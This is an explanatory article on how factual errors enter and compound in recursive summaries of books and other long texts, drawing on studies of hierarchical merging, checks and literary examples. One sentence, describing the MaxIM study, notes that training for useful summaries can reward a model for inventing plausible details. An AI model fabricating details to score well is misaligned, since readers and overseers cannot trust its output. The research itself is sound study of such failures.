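# Hidden factual errors in recursive summaries of long texts

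## How a book is summarized in stages

Recursive summarization condenses a text too long to handle in one piece. A program summarizes each part of the text, then summarizes those summaries, and repeats this until a single summary covers the whole text. Researchers have applied it to novels, court records and long conversations, using language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) to write the summaries. Every stage after the first works only from earlier summaries, and someone who reads the result usually sees neither the original nor the stages in between. If a false statement gets into an early summary, it can end up in the last one with nothing to distinguish it from the statements around it.

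Automatic summaries come in two main types (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*). Extractive summaries consist of fragments copied from the source, while abstractive summaries are newly written text. Copied sentences can mislead when they stand alone, but a newly written sentence may state something that appears nowhere in the source. Extraction still works poorly for fiction, because any one sentence of a narrative tends to describe some small thing. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) give this reason for building an abstractive system in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*.

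### The 2021 system

Wu and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, set the pattern that later book summarizers follow. They took GPT-3, a language model of the time, and trained it further on summaries that people had written and on people's choices between pairs of the model's own summaries. One model did the work at every stage. In outline the procedure needs only a few lines:

```
passages  = split(book)
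summaries = [summarize(p) for p in passages]
while there is more than one summary:
    groups    = group_neighbours(summaries)
    summaries = [summarize(join(g)) for g in groups]
return the one summary left
```

The second line produces the passage summaries. Each pass through the loop then does a round of merges, each of which writes one summary from several lower ones, and nothing in the loop refers to the book. The last line returns the final summary.

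The sizes below are for an average book. Lengths are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. English prose has up to about 1.3 or 1.4 tokens per word.

| Stage | Input to each summary | Summaries per book | Length limit of each | All together, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage summaries | about 600 tokens of the book | about 200 | 128 tokens | 25,600 tokens |
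| First merges | 10 to 13 passage summaries | about 20 | 192 tokens | 3,840 tokens |
| Second merges | up to 8 first merges | about 3 | 384 tokens | 1,150 tokens |
| Final merge | the second merges | 1 | 384 tokens | 384 tokens |

The input sizes, limits and first two counts come from Wu and colleagues; the number of second merges and the last column are calculated from these. Merging usually took three levels and rarely four or more. A book of about 120,000 tokens is reduced to a summary of fewer than 400, a ratio of about 300 to 1, so the summary must leave out nearly everything in the book.

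A passage from the middle of a novel can be hard to follow by itself, so Wu and colleagues gave the model each passage along with as many of its summaries of earlier passages as would fit. For instance, the model received pages 5 and 6 with the last part of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The researchers did the same at the higher levels. They also tried supplying the earlier text itself, which worked less well because the model had too little room to make use of it. A passage and its own summary left room for only about ten full-length summaries of earlier passages, so at the lowest level, the summaries of a long novel's opening soon no longer fit. No passage summary drew on anything later in the book.

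The program split the text by a fixed rule, at paragraph breaks where it could, with some randomness in the exact boundaries. When Wu and colleagues changed only those boundaries, the summaries of the same book varied significantly.

### Why OpenAI split the task

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, including the summary it was writing, and an average book was nearly sixty times that long. The people supervising it could read a whole book, but this took over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took over an hour more. That is more than fifty times as long as a single summarizing task in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time people spent on 100,000 sample summaries and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 whole books. Their raters therefore judged each summary against its direct input rather than the whole book. This suited the project's larger aim of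 learning how people can supervise AI on tasks too long to check directly.

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), a short account for general readers, also points out that a person can trace an event in the final summary back to its source in the text, because the lower summaries remain available. This is an advantage over a summary with no visible history, though people will only trace an event if they doubt it.

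### A running summary, or the whole book at once

Later researchers dropped the special training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) ran the same procedure on GPT-4 and other models using only written instructions, a version usually called hierarchical merging. It compared this with incremental updating, in which the model summarizes the first passage, revises that summary to include each later passage in turn, and compresses it whenever it exceeds a set length. The model always has a summary of the story so far, but details from chapter one must be kept through every later revision to reach the final version. The 100 recent books in the comparison averaged 190,000 tokens, so with passages of 2,048 tokens those details go through about ninety revisions, compared with a handful of merges in hierarchical merging.

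Merging gave the more readable summaries. With GPT-4 and passages of that size, 89.1% of sentences were free of coherence errors (such as gaps, jumps and contradictions) after merging, and 82.5% after updating. Human annotators who compared pairs of summaries found the updated one more detailed 83% of the time and the merged one 11%, yet they preferred the merged one overall by 54% to 44%. The gap in coherence depends on the size of the passages. With Claude 2 and passages of 88,000 tokens, updating was very slightly ahead. None of these figures measures faithfulness to the book, which Chang and colleagues did not score because the books were too long for the checking methods then available.

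Today a model can often read the whole book in one pass. The amount of text a model can take in at once is called its context window. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and the rest of the company's current line, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists one of 1,050,000 tokens. *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at close to half a million words, takes up about 600,000 tokens.

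Models may not use all of that text well. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, two models with million-token windows, summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory, given only the title and author. For most books, the summary from the full text was more complete. The summary from memory scored higher for *Ulysses* and, with some pairings of writer and judge, for *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The same two models judged the summaries for completeness, so the study doesn't show which summaries were more accurate. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that quality drops steeply on demanding tasks as prompts get longer, even within GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the problem may well be smaller in late 2026.

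Recursive summarization is still used, partly because many models still have small context windows. Chrome for Developers' *Scale client-side summarization in small context windows* recommends a "recursive summary of summaries" for very long text on a model that runs in the user's browser. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) used merging with Llama 3.1, an openly released model with a window of 128,000 tokens, on court records averaging 156,000 tokens and novels averaging 133,000. Researchers also still test recursion as a standard method. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for evaluating book summaries, includes both merging and updating, with passages of around 2,048 tokens.

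Price is another reason to summarize in stages. OpenAI doubles the input rate for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A typical novel is shorter than that, but *The Count of Monte Cristo* is longer, and so is a shelf of case files. Some material has no natural end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample code for recursively summarizing a large body of software, and Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic has used the method to monitor AI systems that operate computers. For long dialogues, *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) gives a merge instruction that tells the model to "Preserve all proper nouns, technical terms, and factual details." The model is given only summaries to merge, so the factual details it is told to preserve are whatever those summaries state, right or wrong.

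### Faithfulness and the two checks

A summary is faithful if the source text supports it, whether or not it is true of the real world. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues gave many characters in a Harry Potter book new names and had their model summarize the altered text. The model replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", which is correct in the original series but unfaithful to the altered text, where that character had a different name.

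An omission is a different fault, in which the summary leaves out something important from the source. One of the model's summaries of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. Every statement in such a summary could be faithful, and a checker looking only for false statements would then find nothing wrong.

A sentence can be partly right, so checkers often break a summary into claims, short statements that they can verify one at a time. The invented sentence "After the fire, Clara sells the house to her brother" contains at least three claims: Clara sells the house, the buyer is her brother, and the sale comes after the fire. The source may support two of them and contradict the third.

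The text a checker compares a summary with matters as much as how finely they divide the summary. A section-level check compares one summary in the tree with the text the model directly summarized, which is a passage of the book at the lowest level and a group of other summaries at higher levels. A whole-source check compares a claim in the final summary with the entire original. The tree below shows a book of four passages and omits the earlier summaries that Wu and colleagues supplied as context.

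```
                    F                    final summary
                 /     \
              M1         M2              merges
             /  \       /  \
           S1    S2   S3    S4           passage summaries
           |     |    |     |
           P1    P2   P3    P4           passages of the book
```

| Check | What the checker examines | What the checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|
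| Section-level | S1, S2, S3 and S4, one at a time | P1, P2, P3 or P4, whichever passage lies directly below |
| Section-level | M1 | S1 and S2 |
| Section-level | M2 | S3 and S4 |
| Section-level | F | M1 and M2 |
| Whole-source | each claim in F | P1, P2, P3 and P4 together |

Three of the seven section-level checks here involve no text from the book. A book of the size in OpenAI's system would have about 224 checks, about 24 of which would compare summaries only with other summaries. Each check is quick because the input is never more than a few pages, while a whole-source check can mean reading the novel. *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries for testing error detectors, makes a similar distinction. Some of its summaries are correct, and others contain errors that were inserted deliberately or occurred naturally. Each summary covers several consecutive chapters, so finding an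 error requires checking across chapters as well as local fact-checking.

Suppose S2 contains a false claim about Clara, and the checker who compares S2 with P2 misses it. M1 then repeats the claim and correctly passes its check, because S2 supports it. If F repeats the claim too, it passes for the same reason, so one missed error is enough to make the final summary false even though every check passed.

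In the harder case, every checker is right about the texts they were given. P2 supports S2, S1 and S2 support M1, M1 and M2 support F, and the same holds in the other branches. Concluding from this that the book supports F requires a further assumption, that support from one passage counts as support from the whole book and is preserved through each merge. Without that assumption, can every section-level check pass while the final summary is false of the book?

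## Errors that begin in a single passage

Every check can pass while the final summary is false, because a passage can support a statement that the rest of the book shows to be false. A reader of a story draws the most likely conclusion from the pages at hand and drops it if other pages give reason to doubt it. Philosophers call such conclusions defeasible, unlike the conclusions of a mathematical proof, which new premises never cancel. A passage summary contains many defeasible conclusions, and a checker who has only the same passage will tend to draw the same ones.

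### A request for a hand

Wu and colleagues give an example from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813). In one passage, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues attribute the error to the model not having read the rest of the book.

The paper doesn't identify the passage, but one candidate is the ball in chapter 18, where Mr. Darcy surprises Elizabeth Bennet with "his application for her hand" and she accepts "without knowing what she did". Someone who read only that sentence might well approve a summary in which the two become engaged. In the novel, Elizabeth has only agreed to dance with him, and she turns down his first marriage proposal many chapters later.

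The model would have had more than that sentence, though. The words "those dances" appear about thirty words before the request and "the dancing" about seventy words after it, so any passage of the usual 600 tokens that contained the request would include at least one of them. The first volume has at least two other similar requests, both with dancing mentioned right next to them. If the model was working from one of these scenes, a careful reader of the same passage could have corrected the mistake, so it may be due as much to a weak model as to a short passage.

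A more cautious summary, "Darcy asks for Elizabeth's hand, and she accepts", is true on either reading. Wu and colleagues told the people who wrote and rated summaries to mark a reader's uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]". Sometimes that uncertainty should remain even after someone has read the whole text. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025), a study of ambiguity in stories, discusses a summary that called a story's "strange figure(s)" aliens, although the story never makes clear what they are.

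### Who did what

Wu and colleagues list the faults their raters reported, roughly in order of frequency and severity, starting with confusion between characters. The summaries often got relationships wrong and credited events to the wrong people. Some gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or of the author. Later models have made similar mistakes. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) includes a summary of *The Lord of the Rings* by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in which Sauron observes Saruman. In the script, Saruman uses a seeing stone to observe Sauron, so anyone who compares the summary with that scene can see the error.

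According to Wu and colleagues, long dialogues and misread pronouns made the confusion worse. A pronoun is especially hard to check when the name it stands for is outside the passage. In chapter 18 of *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth asks her sister Jane whether Mr. Bingley knows Mr. Wickham, and Jane replies, "No; he never saw him till the other morning at Meryton." Suppose a passage begins with that reply. They go on to discuss a living (a paid post as a clergyman) left to "him" on conditions, and Wickham's name does not appear again for more than 600 tokens. Mr. Collins, a clergyman, soon joins Elizabeth. A model with only those pages might well conclude that the living was meant for Collins, and a checker with the same pages could not disprove this.

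Titles such as "Miss Bennet" cause similar trouble. *Story Ribbons* (2025), which describes a tool for drawing storylines, reports that models often fail at first to recognize Jane and Miss Bennet as one person. The tool uses a second model to group names that belong to the same character. Grouping would not be enough in *Pride and Prejudice*, because the title refers to different sisters in different scenes. Darcy also calls Elizabeth "Miss Bennet" while they dance.

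### Flashbacks, disguises and late revelations

The raters also found that the model handled flashbacks and scene changes badly, citing *The Midnight Library*, in which other universes break into the story, and *Transcendent Kingdom*, which is not in chronological order. A passage boundary can separate a flashback from the sentence that introduces it. If Clara, the invented character from the earlier examples, quarrels with her mother in the middle of a long memory, "Clara quarrels with her mother" is a fair summary of that passage, even though her mother may have died years before the story opens. The project's guidelines preferred the present tense, which removes one of the few remaining clues that the quarrel is in the past. Wu and colleagues supplied summaries of earlier passages as context, which could prevent this error if one of them mentions the memory or the death.

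The model occasionally chose a quotation that misrepresented a character, for instance when the character was pretending to be someone else. *Story Ribbons* guards against invented quotations by searching the text for an exact match, but that check would pass a line spoken in disguise because the character does say it.

Earlier summaries cannot help when the text reveals the truth only later. In "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story, a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead on the moor. "Someone murders John Straker" is a faithful summary of the opening pages. At the end, Holmes reveals that Straker was trying to lame the horse and that it killed him with a kick. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025), which tests whether models can identify the culprit in a mystery, accordingly lists Straker as the culprit. GPT-4o named the right person in 82.7% of Gupta's trials, but it had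 the whole story.

Characters' lies can also cause this kind of error. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Wickham tells Elizabeth that Darcy cheated him out of a church living, and she believes him until she reads Darcy's letter in the second volume. A summary of Wickham's scene that presents the cheating as fact matches the passage but is wrong about the novel. The summary would be accurate for both if it attributed the claim to him, as in "Wickham says that Darcy cheated him."

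Mysteries also lead to omissions, since a detail may become important only later. The clue in "Silver Blaze" is that the stable dog didn't bark in the night, which suggests that it knew the visitor. Someone summarizing that passage in 128 tokens has little reason to include that detail.

A theme can disappear in much the same way. Wu and colleagues describe a love or resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy notices Elizabeth's dark eyes in chapter 6, and after their dance in chapter 18 there is half a sentence about his "tolerable powerful feeling towards her". A summarizer can reasonably leave out either detail, but if it leaves out such details throughout, the final summary will convey very little of the love between them. The raters complained that many summaries lacked the "essence" of the story.

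### Details from outside the text

A model can also add things it remembers from its training. In the Voldemort case, the model restored a name that the researchers had removed from the text. In another summary, a real actor's name replaced a fictional actor's. The sample summaries that OpenAI published were of books in GPT-3's training data, so Wu and colleagues ran their main evaluation on books from 2020, which the model had never seen. But the model had still learned about the series that some of these books belonged to. A rater noticed that the summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, mentioned characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel.

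Outside knowledge isn't always harmful. The model correctly translated a line of Spanish dialogue, which a good summary may require. It also used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which is true in *Star Wars* but was not in the passage. Whether that detail is faithful to the book depends on what the other pages contain.

Replacing the names in familiar stories gives some idea of how much models rely on memory. Jiang and Ferraro (2024) did this in *Beyond Math* for six tests based on television, films and novels. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the speaker in television dialogue fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. The new names changed the accuracy of three human readers by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the altered text was not much harder to follow. The ROUGE score for GPT-4o's summaries of television episodes fell from 37.5 to 28.7. ROUGE counts words shared with a reference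 summary, so the drop does not show that the new summaries contained more false statements.

Gupta's results are more mixed. Models named the culprit less accurately when the characters' names were swapped, as one would expect if they were recalling known solutions. Accuracy rose again when the new names came from *Harry Potter* or belonged to film stars, which is hard to explain by memory of the original stories.

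### Reading or remembering

Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write ten summaries of each of 25 classics, five from memory and five from the full text. For the full-text summaries, the researchers left the title and author out of the instructions and told the models to use no previous knowledge. A judge model then compared each memory-based summary with each full-text one. Each of these 25 comparisons counted as 1 if the memory-based summary was more complete, −1 if the full-text one was, and 0 for a tie, so a book's total could range from −25 to 25.

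The average across all books was negative for every pairing of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20, a clear win for the full text. Four books stood out:

- *Ulysses* had positive scores in most pairings.
- *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some.
- *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −3 and −25 when GPT-4.1 did.

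The researchers read some of the summaries of these four books and generally agreed with the judges. They also found some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* unfinished, which is partly why the summaries written from memory won. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, they suggest that the model missed information in the middle of a very long text, though they did not test this.

These scores measure completeness, not faithfulness. The judging prompt contained the two summaries but not the book, so an invented episode could raise a summary's score. Of the two judges, GPT-4.1 favoured remembered summaries more than Gemini did. The full-text summaries may also have contained remembered material, since the researchers had only told the models not to use any. The books were famous and mostly Western, and the models read each in a single pass. The study shows that models can retell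 a famous plot at length without the text, so they could fill a gap in a passage from memory. It did not test whether they do so when summarizing one passage at a time.

### What a reader of the passage can detect

The table sorts these errors by what a careful reader could notice from the passage and its summary alone.

| Error | Example | What the reader can detect | Where the deciding evidence lies |
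|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed roles | Sauron observes Saruman | The error itself | In the passage |
| Phrase with two meanings | A dance becomes an engagement | The error if dancing comes up, otherwise at most the ambiguity | In nearby sentences |
| Detail added from memory | Trilogy characters in the prequel | That the passage does not mention them | In the whole book |
| Open question settled | "Strange figure(s)" become aliens | That the passage leaves the question open | Nowhere, as the author left it open |
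| Pronoun or title that refers back | The living goes to Collins | That the passage does not identify the man | Usually on earlier pages |
| Unmarked flashback | Clara quarrels with her dead mother | Nothing | Usually on earlier pages |
| Lie, disguise or false assumption | Someone murders Straker | Nothing, unless the passage hints at it | On later pages |
| Clue left out | The quiet dog | Nothing, as the omission looks reasonable | On later pages |
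| Theme left out | Darcy's growing love | Nothing, as each omission looks reasonable | Across the book |

Several of these answers depend on how strict the reader is. A reader will accept the claim about Collins and the living if it only has to be consistent with the passage, but not if the passage has to establish it. The reader's memory matters too. A *Harry Potter* fan may see "you-know-who" in the altered text and "Voldemort" in the summary and notice nothing wrong.

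A strict check can count true claims as errors, because a claim missing from one passage may be stated in another. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave models whole novels and asked for short summaries in answer to questions. They checked each answer against only the 4,000-token stretch of the book that the question came from. By this test, 42% of the sentences in answers about themes and 45% in answers about events were unfaithful, but some of these may have accurately reported other chapters. Most of the 16 novels came out after January 2025, too late to be in the models' training data, so memory of the books can explain few of the errors.

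Dr. Watson, who narrates "Silver Blaze", calls Straker's death a murder near the start of the story. Even the strictest checker would approve that claim if given only that passage, and would be right to do so.

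## What merging does to an error

A false claim in a passage summary reaches the final summary only if it survives every merge above it. Take Straker's death again, and suppose that three of the passage summaries for "Silver Blaze" are:

- A: Someone murders John Straker, and the racehorse in his care disappears.
- B: The police arrest Fitzroy Simpson, a bookmaker, on suspicion of killing Straker.
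- C: Holmes explains that the horse killed Straker with a kick.

A is faithful to its passage but false for the story as a whole. The table uses invented wording to show some things the model might do with A.

| In the merge, the model | Example | True of the story? | Supported by the summaries merged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the false claim | From A and B: "A racehorse disappears, and the police arrest a bookmaker." | Yes | Yes |
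| Repeats it | From A and B: "Someone murders Straker, and the police arrest Simpson." | No | Yes |
| Gives it more weight | From A and B: "The story is about the murder of John Straker." | No | Yes |
| Corrects it | From A and C: "Straker's death looks like murder, but the horse killed him." | Yes | Yes |
| Hides a conflict | From A and C: "Holmes solves Straker's murder." | No | By A but not by C |
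| Adds a new false claim | From A and B: "Simpson murders Straker." | No | No |

Someone checking a merge against A and B can reject the claim that Simpson committed the murder, because an arrest doesn't prove guilt, but they have no grounds for rejecting the claim that there was a murder.

The model needs A and C in the same merge to correct the claim of murder. In OpenAI's system, a first merge covers 10 to 13 passages, or roughly 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of the book. "Silver Blaze" is nearly twice that long, so the death and its explanation would probably come together only in the last merge, if both were still in the summaries by then. In *Pride and Prejudice*, about a third of the novel separates Wickham's lie from Darcy's letter. By the time the two accounts are in the same merge, each may have shrunk to a clause.

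When summaries conflict, the model has no other evidence to show which is right, and neither did the people who rated its work. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to consult the book when the summaries were contradictory or confusing. They decided against it because their models could take in so little text and because it would have complicated the software and the raters' task.

Their guidelines may also have encouraged the model to hide conflicts. Raters scored coherence as well as accuracy, and a coherent summary was one that would not seem confusing or illogical to someone who ignored the source. A merge that reports a murder and then a fatal kick, with no explanation, is less coherent by that definition than one that says "Holmes solves Straker's murder."

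*HALoGEN* (2025), a study of false statements by language models, gives some idea of where new errors come from. The researchers examined 100 unsupported statements from ordinary summaries. Among the more useful models, 83% of the errors came from mishandling the text and 17% from adding an outside fact. If merges are similar, most of their new errors are muddled versions of the lower summaries, and a careful section-level check could find them.

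### Romeo's poison

OpenAI published sample trees for public-domain works, including *Romeo and Juliet*. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the play's 25,433 words became 72 passage summaries totalling 5,809 words, then 7 merged summaries totalling 692, and then a final summary of 116.

That final summary, quoted in Panofind's *Summary of Documents*, includes the sentence "Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave." In the play, Romeo buys the poison because he has heard that Juliet is dead, and he takes it himself in her tomb (Shakespeare Birthplace Trust, *Romeo and Juliet*).

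A reader on an internet forum traced the mistake to what Romeo tells the poison after buying it: "go with me to Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee." Romeo doesn't say here whom he means to kill. The reader thought that one snippet of the play had grown to a tenth of the final summary, and that the surrounding text was not enough to correct the mistake.

The sentence takes up 9 of the summary's 116 words, or about 8%, whereas Romeo's two lines make up less than 0.1% of the play. Anything included in so short a summary takes up a larger share of it than of the play, and the purchase of the poison belongs there. The larger share makes the mistake more serious but doesn't explain how it arose.

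Missing context is a more likely cause. The average passage was about 350 words long, and the news of Juliet's death comes roughly 500 words before the lines about her grave. A typical passage containing those lines would not include the news, so the model would have had to rely on its summaries of earlier passages. But a careful checker with the same passage should still have noticed the error, because Romeo asks for something that will kill its "life-weary taker", and the mention of Juliet's grave suggests that she is already dead and the poison is not for her.

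The mistake may also have arisen in one of the two merges. A passage summary might have correctly said that Romeo buys poison to use at Juliet's grave, and a model shortening this could easily have written that he buys it to kill Juliet. Panofind and the forum reader quote only the final sentence, which is consistent with either explanation. In both cases the model could probably have corrected the error, since Romeo's suicide comes only a few scenes later and should have been in the summaries used in at least one merge.

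Panofind quotes another error from the same summary, which lists "Romeo and his love, Juliet" among Capulet's guests and then says that Romeo sees Juliet and falls in love with her. In the play, Romeo loves Rosaline before the feast, and her name is on the guest list. Juliet is the host's daughter. Perhaps a lower summary mentioned "his love" without naming her, and the model filled in the name that appeared most often elsewhere. Someone who has never read the play can see that something is wrong here, but would notice nothing wrong in the sentence about the poison.

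Praxis' *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!* quotes a lower-level summary of the balcony scene. In that summary, Juliet asks Romeo whether he is Romeo and a Montague, and "Romeo says that he is neither." In the play, he answers that he is neither if she dislikes either name. The summary omits that condition, so a merged summary could reasonably include the claim that Romeo hides his identity from Juliet. The lower-level summary would support that claim, although the play does not.

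Panofind later obtained a summary of the play from ChatGPT that describes the poison correctly but repeatedly calls the play a novel. This summary is several times longer than OpenAI's, and ChatGPT may well have reproduced the plot from its training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether newer models merge summaries better.

### Contradictions that survive

Some of the final summaries in Wu and colleagues' paper contradict themselves. In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one summary, her friend Mo dies in the crash instead, but is at a wedding two paragraphs later. Raters who had read the book gave this summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy.

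Another summary, of *Transcendent Kingdom*, reports the same death twice. In the novel, Gifty's brother Nana, also called Buzz, dies of an overdose after a basketball injury. According to the summary, Buzz dies three months after the parents arrive in America, and Nana dies later in a car park. A reader would conclude that Gifty lost two brothers. The summary scored 4 for accuracy.

Merging summaries may itself cause confusion over names. The sample summary of *Frankenstein* refers to the same man as "the stranger", "the narrator" and "Victor", and has the author, Mary Shelley, rescue him from a sledge. Each label could have been reasonable in the lower-level summary it came from. Wu and colleagues thought that joining summaries probably worsened their model's confusion between characters.

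*BooookScore*, the study that compared merging with a running summary, counted contradictions among other faults. Four annotators read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, but not the books themselves, and marked whatever confused them. They marked 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Chang and colleagues had annotators review one another's marks, and the annotators upheld about 80% of them.

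| Problem | Running summary, per 100 sentences | Merging, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, place or object | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Unexplained event | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Missing cause or motive | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump in the story | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Repetition | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Merging did better on everything except inconsistency. These rates imply only about 30 to 40 inconsistencies for each method, so the tiny difference does not show that merging creates more contradictions. It does suggest that merging's large advantage in readability doesn't extend to consistency.

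An annotator without the book can notice a false claim only if it clashes with something else. In an example Chang and colleagues give from Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning*, Claude 2's summary names the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari, while GPT-4's summary gives his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. A careful reader can spot GPT-4's mistake from the summary alone but would need the novel to find Claude 2's. A model that became better at removing contradictions would score better on this measure whether it removed the false claim or the true one.

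### How errors could add up

A simple model shows how much depends on what the merges keep. It is an illustration, and the values below are invented. Let e be the share of claims that are false before a merge. Let r be how likely the merge is to keep a false claim compared with a true one, so that r = 2 means twice as likely. Let q be the chance that a true claim becomes false in the rewriting. The share of false claims after the merge, e′, is then:

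```
e′ = q + (1 − q) × re / (re + 1 − e)
```

Suppose a merge starts with 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, and keeps a tenth of the true ones, which leaves 98. If r = 2, it keeps false claims at twice that rate, which leaves 4. The false share is then 4 out of 102, or 3.9%. If the rewriting also corrupts 2% of the 98 true claims, the false share rises to 5.8%. These percentages would be the same if the merge kept half of the true claims or a hundredth of them, because only the relative rate r matters.

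With e and q both starting at 2%, three merges give:

| | Passage summaries | After one merge | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| r = 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| r = 2 | 2.0% | 5.8% | 12.8% | 24% |

In a final summary of 30 claims, that is about one, two or seven false claims. As merges continue, the share of false claims levels off at q/(1 − r) if r is below 1 − q, and keeps rising otherwise. For r = 0.5, it levels off at 4%.

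Perfect section-level checks on the merges would catch every new false claim, making q zero, but they would miss false claims that the lower summaries support. With r = 1 the share would then stay at 2%, but with r = 2 it would reach 14% after three merges, even though every merge had correctly passed its check.

The value of r is likely to be low for some errors and high for others. Important facts tend to recur in many passages, while a misreading may appear in only one, which makes it easier to drop. But some errors are more dramatic than the truth. A merge would probably leave out one of Elizabeth Bennet's dances, but any sensible summarizer would include her engagement. Position in the book also matters. Raters found that OpenAI's model focused more on earlier material, and readers of a mystery get most of their false impressions from its early pages.

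The formula also assumes that q is the same at every level and that a merge never turns a false claim into a true one. It treats claims as independent, although a wrong name can make every sentence about a character false.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of r or q for merges in book summaries. A researcher could estimate both by checking every claim at every level against the whole book and recording which ones the next merge kept. That would be a lot of work for a tree with 224 summaries, but the researcher could start with a short story.

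### Evidence from the levels of a tree

The 2021 project provides indirect evidence that errors build up. Raters scored summaries from 1 to 7, and summaries of whole books got significantly lower scores than summaries from any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from every level, and write that errors at lower levels "compound at each composition task".

The comparison can't establish this by itself. People who rated a whole-book summary had read the book, so they could notice faults that raters with only the direct input could not see. Their scores also covered overall quality, including omissions and coherence. Even if every merge were perfect, scores could drop at the top level because those raters compared the summary with the book.

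When the researchers trained their model further on passage summaries, its first merges generally got better ratings too. This is consistent with poor passage summaries harming the merges. But the same model wrote both, so the training may simply have made it a better summarizer, and the researchers did not measure the effect systematically.

They also tested how useful the summaries were for answering questions about books and film scripts. A separate model's answers scored 21.0 on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, when it used the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when it used the final summary. The lower-level summaries are longer and more detailed, so the drop probably reflects omissions more than false claims.

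Checking also gets harder higher up the tree. Raters worked from worse summaries towards the top, and they agreed with one another less often when they found those summaries less coherent. A section-level check is therefore likely to be least reliable for the least coherent merges. The model also had to merge somewhat unfamiliar summaries, especially near the top, because it had trained on summaries from other versions of itself. Both problems could make q larger at higher levels.

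*RAPTOR* (2024) comes closest to tracing errors from level to level. It describes a system that groups related pieces of text, summarizes each group and repeats the process, building a tree that a program can search for answers to questions. In one example, a summary describes two characters, Ajor and Co-Tan, as sisters. The text it summarizes includes the words "your father will not permit it—Jor, my father", which might suggest a shared father, but the researchers classed the claim as a hallucination (an unsupported statement by a model). They reviewed the parent summaries and found that no hallucinations had spread to higher layers.

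This is some evidence that r can be low, at least for small mistakes. The researchers describe the hallucinations they found as generally minor, and a claim that two women are sisters is easy to leave out of a summary of an adventure story. Merges drop most true claims too, so estimating r properly would require knowing how many true claims from the same summaries survived. The finding gives little reason to expect a low r for errors about central plot points, such as Romeo's poison.

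*DTCRS* (2026), which describes a newer way of building such trees, cites this result to support the view that slight hallucinations have no significant effect on question answering. That may be true when a program can also retrieve the original text, but a reader of a final summary doesn't have that text to check against.

Ou and Lapata, who add source text to the merges, warn that recursive merging can amplify hallucinations. Early errors can also cause later ones in AI research agents. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found that, in systems from Google and OpenAI, over 57% of the errors that led to others arose in the first third of the work.

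*MaxIM* (2026) argues that training a model only to write useful running summaries can reward it for making up plausible details that happen to help with the task. It proposes also rewarding the model for keeping each new summary closely tied to its immediate input, which consists of the previous summary and the latest events. This should reduce q in the formula, but if the previous summary is wrong, staying close to it preserves the error.

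### A hundred retellings

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested what happens when language models work repeatedly from their own output. They took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections, covering books, film scripts and news. A model translated each text from English into another language and back 100 times. The main models were small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with eight and seven billion parameters. After each round, the researchers used FActScore, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, to split the text into claims and measure the share that the original supported.

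In one chain through Thai, the original news item was about a lorry driver who was fined when slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a falling rock. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision and an explosion. The number stayed at 50,000 throughout, but it was first the car's value, then a fine and finally a payment. Every version was a readable sentence, and someone who saw only the last one would have no reason to suspect that the original was about a lorry.

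The language made a large difference. The figures below are the average change per round in the book texts' FActScore, which ranges from 0 to 1.

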